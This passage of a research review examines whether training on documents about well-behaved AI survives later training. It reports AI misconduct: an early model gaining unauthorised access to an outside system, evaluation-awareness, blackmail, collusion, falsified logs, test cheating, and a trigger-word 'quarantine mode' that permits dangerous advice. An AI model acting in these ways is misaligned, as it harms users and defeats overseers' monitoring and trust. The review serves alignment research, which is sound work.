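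Such evidence depends on how well monitoring catches incidents. Anthropic did not discover the false murder tip of 18 July until 28 September. In August it found that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January, two months before METR's review. The incident happened during an evaluation, not in public use, so it doesn't directly contradict METR's argument, but it shows that incidents can go unnoticed for months.

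For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search found the four known break-ins and nothing else of similar severity, but it could find only incidents that the first scan flagged and Claude recognised as serious. Even a perfect search of past behaviour would not establish what the models would do if given more power or a stronger temptation.

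By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

METR reviewed that assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited,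 not because alignment training or safeguards had made the models safe. If limited capabilities explain why nothing catastrophic has happened, the absence of a catastrophe is hardly evidence that the stories worked.

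## Whether the effect survives later training and contrary examples

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) provides the kind of matched comparison that Anthropic's released models lack, using a large OpenAI model and the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. The documents still affected answers to questions resembling them, but made little consistent difference on realistic tests. In other studies, as few as 164 contrary examples or a few thousand unrelated ones removed most of an effect. Very little of the text in these studies was fiction, so they are only indirect evidence about stories.

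### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI behaves well, and another on the same number of documents in which an AI behaves badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training, which might have strengthened or interfered with the documents' effect. The three models ended up about equally capable.

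The researchers don't say what share of these documents was fiction. One fictional document, *The Watcher Within*, is a film pitch about an AI called Astra that checks another AI's code. The pitch opens with a summary in which Astra chooses transparency.

On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the model trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which were less like the documents. All three models scored much higher than the original models, so there was less bad behaviour for good documents to prevent.

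Seven further tests used conversations. Among other things, they measured compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT use, and behavior in a blackmail scenario. On five of the seven, the models trained on good documents scored about the same as those trained on bad ones. The models trained on good documents did better on blackmail but worse on a benchmark of hard choices about human well-being.

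Both models also did at least as well as the model with no documents on all seven tests, and substantially better on those same two. If documents about good and bad AI both help, their subject may matter more than how the AI in them behaves. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more salient, which might help a model pick up good tendencies during reinforcement learning. That is a little surprising because the rewards were for solving reasoning problems, but scores did improve during reinforcement learning on every conversation test except blackmail. The documents may instead have made the models better at recognising when they were being tested, which the researchers did not measure.

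Even training on text about badly behaved AI helped in the blackmail tests, which shows why Anthropic's story experiment needed a control trained on such text.

The last tests gave the models tools and tasks. Some checked for secret rule-breaking, and others set coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model trained on good documents did best on tests of colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking a long document. Averaged over all the tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

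### A charter, a profit motive and 164 examples

OpenAI's later training was not designed to contradict the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026 by a team mainly at Arcadia Impact, tested what happens when some of the later training does contradict them. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. A clerk can either maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which admits only crews that meet certain conditions and then ranks them by a fixed series of tie-breakers.

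In one example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Kest's crew has a skill rating of 5 and would cost 405 coins in total, while the next cheapest, Uvara's, has a rating of 2 and would cost 510. Kest's crew is the cheapest and the only one rated 4 or higher, so the charter and the profit motive both lead to hiring it. If Uvara had asked for 350 coins, the charter would still lead to hiring Kest's crew, but the profit motive would lead to hiring Uvara's.

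The team trained some models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, others on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and controls on unrelated text. The documents imitated 68 kinds of mostly workplace writing, such as manuals, incident reports, logbooks and email threads, and none were meant as fiction. About half worked through a particular case, so they had some events and decisions but hardly a plot. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, trained on about 47.5 million tokens of text repeated four times, for a total of 190 million.

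After general training as an assistant, the researchers trained each model on 8,192 examples of voyages with the correct choice of crew. In the basic version, the two rules always agreed. In the others, 164 examples (2%) were replaced with cases in which the rules disagreed and the answer followed one of them. The researchers then tested the models on new cases in which the rules disagreed. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air's choice matched the charter.

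| Later examples | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules always agree | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 164 examples favour profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 164 examples favour the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |

Only 164 examples, 2% of the total, could distinguish the rules, and all of them favoured profit. They lowered the rate from 90% to 13% with the charter documents and from 37% to 5% in the control. The charter documents' advantage over the control therefore shrank from 53 points to 8, about 15% of its original size.

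The effect of the profit documents lasted better. When the rules always agreed, the model trained on these documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, compared with 55% for the control. After 164 examples favouring the charter, the figures were 46% and 9%, so the gap was still 37 points. The researchers note that this was the only case of significant resistance. The medium-sized Gemma models kept little or none of their advantage in either direction, and the smallest had never gained one.

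Training on a billion tokens of charter documents instead of 190 million helped only slightly. The model still followed the charter in only 17% of cases after the 164 profit examples. In another version, 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. Even with this balance, most of the documents' benefit disappeared. We would expect this if recent, direct examples interfere with earlier training, and it is hard to reconcile with strong elasticity.

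The change appeared only in the assignments, not in conversation. The charter-trained models with and without the 164 profit examples knew the charter about equally well, and claimed about equally often to prefer following rules to making money. At similar rates, they also brought the charter's rules into unrelated questions, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses. A developer who tested the model trained on the profit examples by asking about its values would have concluded that the charter training had lasted.

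The correct crew under the charter usually cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. When all the examples had fitted both rules, the charter-trained model kept choosing that crew as the researchers raised its price. After the 164 profit examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose.

### Rules that no example showed

Developers want documents to teach good behaviour for situations that later training never covers. To test whether they can, the researchers used training examples that always followed the charter but never depended on two of its seven rules, both of which the documents described. One rule excludes crews that have already completed three voyages that week, and the other breaks ties in favour of crews with more deferrals that quarter.

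GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly in 53% of cases that depended on these two rules, compared with 19% for its control. Gemma 3 27B chose correctly in 37%, compared with 26% for its control. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, but so did the controls, which were not trained on the documents. The documents therefore helped most with the rules that had no examples, though not enough to make the models reliable.

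Some of that help came from worked cases in the documents. When the researchers replaced the cases for the two rules with general descriptions of the same length, the benefit shrank in both models. They also removed the worked cases for every rule from Gemma 3 12B's documents, then trained the model on examples that fitted both motives. It followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% for a model whose documents included worked cases and 22% for a control.

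This is the study's most encouraging result for training on stories, although it didn't involve any. A story about a clerk who passes over a cheap crew is a worked case, whereas an essay on the importance of charters is not. If models learn behaviour mainly from seeing decisions, short stories built around a decision might work better than general praise of good AI. The result also suggests that describing good character may not be enough.

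Results were similar for a second invented subject, a programming language called Python 4. Models were first trained on documents about eight of its rules, then on programs that demonstrated four of them. Before training on the programs, the largest model used the other four rules in about 75% of test problems designed to require them. After 1,024 training examples, it used them in about 50%, while the smallest model fell from 48% to 9%. Training on examples that merely omitted these rules, without contradicting them, was enough to weaken what the documents had taught.

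### Rewards instead of examples

The researchers also replaced the example assignments with reinforcement learning. They used Gemma 4 26B and rewarded correct assignments on voyages where the two rules agreed, so a model could earn the full reward by following either rule.

After reinforcement learning, the charter-trained model was only 8 points more likely than the control to follow the charter when the models answered without reasoning first. Both usually chose the cheapest crew, perhaps because it is easier to find than the one that satisfies several rules in order. The difference was much larger after supervised training on the same kind of voyages. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to elicit a disposition even when the rewards are compatible with it.

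With reasoning switched on, the charter documents gave a moderate advantage, which reinforcement learning reduced slightly. The model often reasoned about the charter and sometimes quoted phrases it could only have learned from the documents, but still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and clerks in a made-up port are in a very different situation from an assistant deciding whether to deceive its developers. But because the setting was invented, the models had no earlier knowledge of the charter, so the researchers could be fairly sure where the models had learned it.

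### Repeating an earlier success

The same team tried to reproduce a more favourable result from *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li and colleagues. In that paper's method, a model trains on documents about its developer's rules and the reasons for them, then on conversations that follow the rules. Li and colleagues found that the documents gave some protection when later training conversations broke the rules.

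*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* confirms this, but with a much steeper rise in misbehaviour. The next table gives Qwen2.5-32B's misalignment rate on a honeypot evaluation.

| Later conversations that broke the rules | With documents | Without documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% | 38 points |
| 2% | 31% | 65% | 34 points |

When 2% of the training conversations were bad, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 31% of the time, five times as often as before. The researchers treat this as evidence of fragility. But the model without the documents got worse by almost as much, so about 89% of the documents' advantage remained. The 31% rate matters for deciding whether to release the model, while the remaining gap between the models shows whether the documents had a lasting effect.

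The charter experiment was a much harsher test because none of its other examples supported the charter over profit, while here the other 98% of conversations followed the rules and supported the documents. When bad conversations made up 20% of the total, the model trained on the documents reached a misalignment rate of 67%, the same as a model trained on neither the documents nor the rule-following conversations. Another model, Qwen3-32B, got worse more gradually and reached its own starting rate only when 80% of the conversations were bad.

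Another part of the replication tested whether documents change what a model learns from later examples, or simply have an effect of their own. The documents gave either patriotism or low prices as the reason for a liking for cream cheese, and the later examples showed only the liking. The researchers then measured whether the model had become more patriotic or keener on low prices in general. For a trait T, they calculated:

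interaction = (T with both − T with examples only) − (T with documents only − T with neither)

In six of 12 cases (six models, two traits each), the documents clearly had more effect when the examples followed than when they did not. The difference was marginal in one case and indistinguishable from zero in five. In several models, patriotism was stronger without the cheese examples than with them. Documents can shape what later examples teach, but in models of this kind they do so inconsistently.

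### Compassion that faded

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals, a value that ordinary safety training neither teaches nor opposes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents linking this concern with good results and with the character of a helpful AI assistant. The documents imitated institutional reports and policy papers and contained no stories. They trained a second model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

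Both models then took a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, before and after training on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated examples | Documents | Questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The document-trained model's advantage had almost vanished after 5,000 examples, although none of them argued against compassion. This was partly because the question-and-answer model improved by 11 points. Both models had been trained on animal welfare, and without a control that hadn't, the table can't show how much compassion remained in either. The first comparison is also uneven, because the document-trained model learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the question-and-answer model from only 0.19 million.

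A separate experiment used a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The model trained on animal documents showed more compassion towards people than the control did, even though its training had not mentioned people. This difference was still significant after ordinary fine-tuning, so some effects of the documents may last even when the advantage on the main test does not.

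In March 2026, the paper was called *Document-tuning for robust alignment to animals*. The new title drops "robust", and the abstract now says that the advantage disappears. But the list of contributions still says that the gains "survive subsequent conventional fine-tuning", and the conclusion still says that training on documents was more robust than training on questions and answers. The gap between the two models was still significant after 2,500 examples. However, the document-trained model had lost 29 points by then, while the model trained on questions and answers had lost none, so the remaining gap is weak support for calling document training more robust.

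Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from Tice and colleagues' because they trained a finished assistant on documents, whereas Tice's team started from scratch. That could matter, but their own evidence is mixed. By their description, they started from a base model in an experiment on linking compassion to AI identity, and ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced that model's compassion, though reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not. The documents worked better when they presented compassion as a trait of AI assistants, which fits the idea that a model has to connect the text to the Assistant.

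Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have favoured answers in its own style and inflated the scores. Documents that two other models wrote from the same templates led to lower scores.

### Traits for Gemini

Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes training on both documents and conversations. The documents were Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. The listed types don't include fiction. In the conversations, Gemini displayed those traits while giving difficult advice.

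The tests were deliberately unlike the conversations. In one, Gemini played a therapist and another model played a client who described increasingly serious delusions. In another, an AI auditor spent five turns trying to make Gemini violate a trait, changing its approach as it went. The conversations improved results on all four safety tests, and the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the benefit of the conversations.

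These gains came after weeks of failure. Early models could describe the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation, and many lost general ability. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant seemed to help, as did removing patterns that the generated documents repeated too often. In one such pattern, a character is annoyed with Gemini and then realises it was right, a plot that anyone writing stories about good AI could easily overuse.

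The researchers ran few controlled comparisons of these changes, so their advice is mostly informed guesswork. They also did not follow the training with a long stage of reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their results are good evidence that the traits carried over to new situations, but leave it largely unclear whether later training would remove those traits.

### Preparing a model for bad training

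Documents might also help by telling a model how to interpret bad examples before it sees any. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea. The researchers added a new word to a model's vocabulary as the name of a "quarantine" mode, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents saying that AIs may misbehave in this mode but behave normally outside it.

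Most of the documents were demonstrations rather than fiction. They were transcripts of an AI misbehaving, each followed by a researcher's commentary. In one, a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm asks what to do, and the AI blames muscle soreness. The researcher explains that the AI would normally tell the user to get emergency help, but is in quarantine mode.

After training the 120-billion-parameter model as a general assistant, the researchers trained it on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with a prompt saying it was in quarantine mode. When they tested it without that prompt, it gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but no documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model trained on the documents still picked up harmless habits from the same examples, such as answering in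 German.

When reinforcement learning rewarded dangerous advice, an ordinary model misbehaved almost all the time. In every run, models trained on documents covering several kinds of misbehaviour almost never misbehaved outside quarantine mode. But in a harder version that also rewarded following formatting instructions, some of the misbehaviour returned when the test questions included such instructions.

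Jose and Stastny's documents about cheating had failed to stop the effects of bad training from spreading. A likely reason O'Brien and colleagues had more success is that they put the special word in the prompt throughout the bad training, which marked when the documents applied. A plain instruction to give harmful advice, used during training and removed afterwards, worked at least as well on most of their tests without special documents.

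The protection was also fragile. Telling the finished model in ordinary English that it was "in quarantine mode" raised the rate of dangerous advice from 21% to 51%, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43%. The method did not work consistently in a model with 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion, perhaps because the researchers had tuned it only for the middle size.

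In a separate series of models, adding more documents eventually made dangerous advice more common. The rate was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to learn the misbehaviour in the documents better than the condition attached to it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what rewarding misbehaviour does to models with a trained character, avoided this risk by rejecting any document in which the assistant broke its constitution, even if the document called this a failure. Writers of stories about temptation might take the same precaution by letting the character consider the bad option without choosing it.

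### Why the studies disagree

The table sets these experiments beside the two main positive results. Token counts include repeated text where the researchers report it.

| Study | Added text | Fiction | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens of scenarios | Perhaps a third | Conversations and preferences, some about safety | About 81% of the effect remained on similar questions |
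| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about the constitution | Some, share not given | Reinforcement learning on harmlessness | The advantage remained on several tests |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens from the first study | Share not given | Reasoning, no safety training | Remained on similar questions, mostly absent elsewhere |
| *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* | 190 million tokens about a charter | None intended | 8,192 examples, 164 of them contrary | About 15% remained |
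| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | About 5 million tokens of reports | None | 5,000 unrelated examples | Advantage over question-and-answer training gone |
| Google DeepMind | Documents about Gemini's traits | None listed | Conversations showing the traits | Improvement on most new tests |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 300 million tokens of transcripts | None | Training on dangerous advice | Less misbehaviour, but prompts could revive it |

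Differences in how closely the tests resembled the training text explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI varied this similarity while keeping the models the same, and the documents had less effect as the tests became less like them. Tice and colleagues found their large effect on questions similar to their documents, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Similarity can't explain everything, though. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements on tests that did not resemble their stories, and the advantage in the animal study faded even though the test stayed the same.

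The direction of later training probably matters as well. Tice and colleagues used post-training that included about 150,000 conversations and 26,000 preference pairs about safety, and that repeated multiple-choice questions in a format like the test's. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded only harmlessness. In both cases, later training pushed the model in roughly the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reasoning training did not aim at good conduct, and the 164 profit examples pushed against the documents.

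Yet later training on unrelated material does not always erase an effect. In Tice's models, the effect lasted through 728 million tokens of ordinary questions and programming exercises, whereas 5,000 instructions were enough to erase it in the animal study. Nobody has trained one model on the same documents and then compared safety training with reasoning training. That would be the most useful missing experiment, and OpenAI could have done it by adding a second set of three models. The nearest substitute is the charter study's comparison of supervised examples with reinforcement learning, which found a large difference.

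The amount of text is a weaker explanation. OpenAI says 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Tice and colleagues got a lasting effect from about 500 million at the end of training. A larger model might need more text, or less if it learns more from each document. In the charter study, using about five times as much text added only four points of resistance to contrary examples, and in the quarantine study too much text did harm.

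Differences between the models are harder to rule out. OpenAI's model was more capable, reasoned before it answered and behaved better from the start. Any of these differences could shrink the measured effect, and the experiment did not separate their effects. It may also matter whether researchers start with a base model or a finished assistant, but the only evidence for that is Google DeepMind's experience and a comparison between unrelated studies.

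Some effects may also come from damage to the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined models that researchers had deliberately given a fault, some of them by training on synthetic documents. In one set, 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned a fictional AI or laboratory from the training documents, often when the question had nothing to do with AI. Critics replied that an unusual training format probably explained some of the other problems, and that several of the models were never meant to be normal assistants. Still, a model that is mostly repeating its training documents could appear to have a lasting disposition.

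The effect of the type of text remains almost untested. In the charter study, worked cases did better than general descriptions, but none of these experiments compared fiction with non-fiction and then continued training. Researchers could test this fairly easily with the charter documents by rewriting each worked case as a short story about a clerk, keeping the facts and length the same, and adding the same 164 contrary examples.
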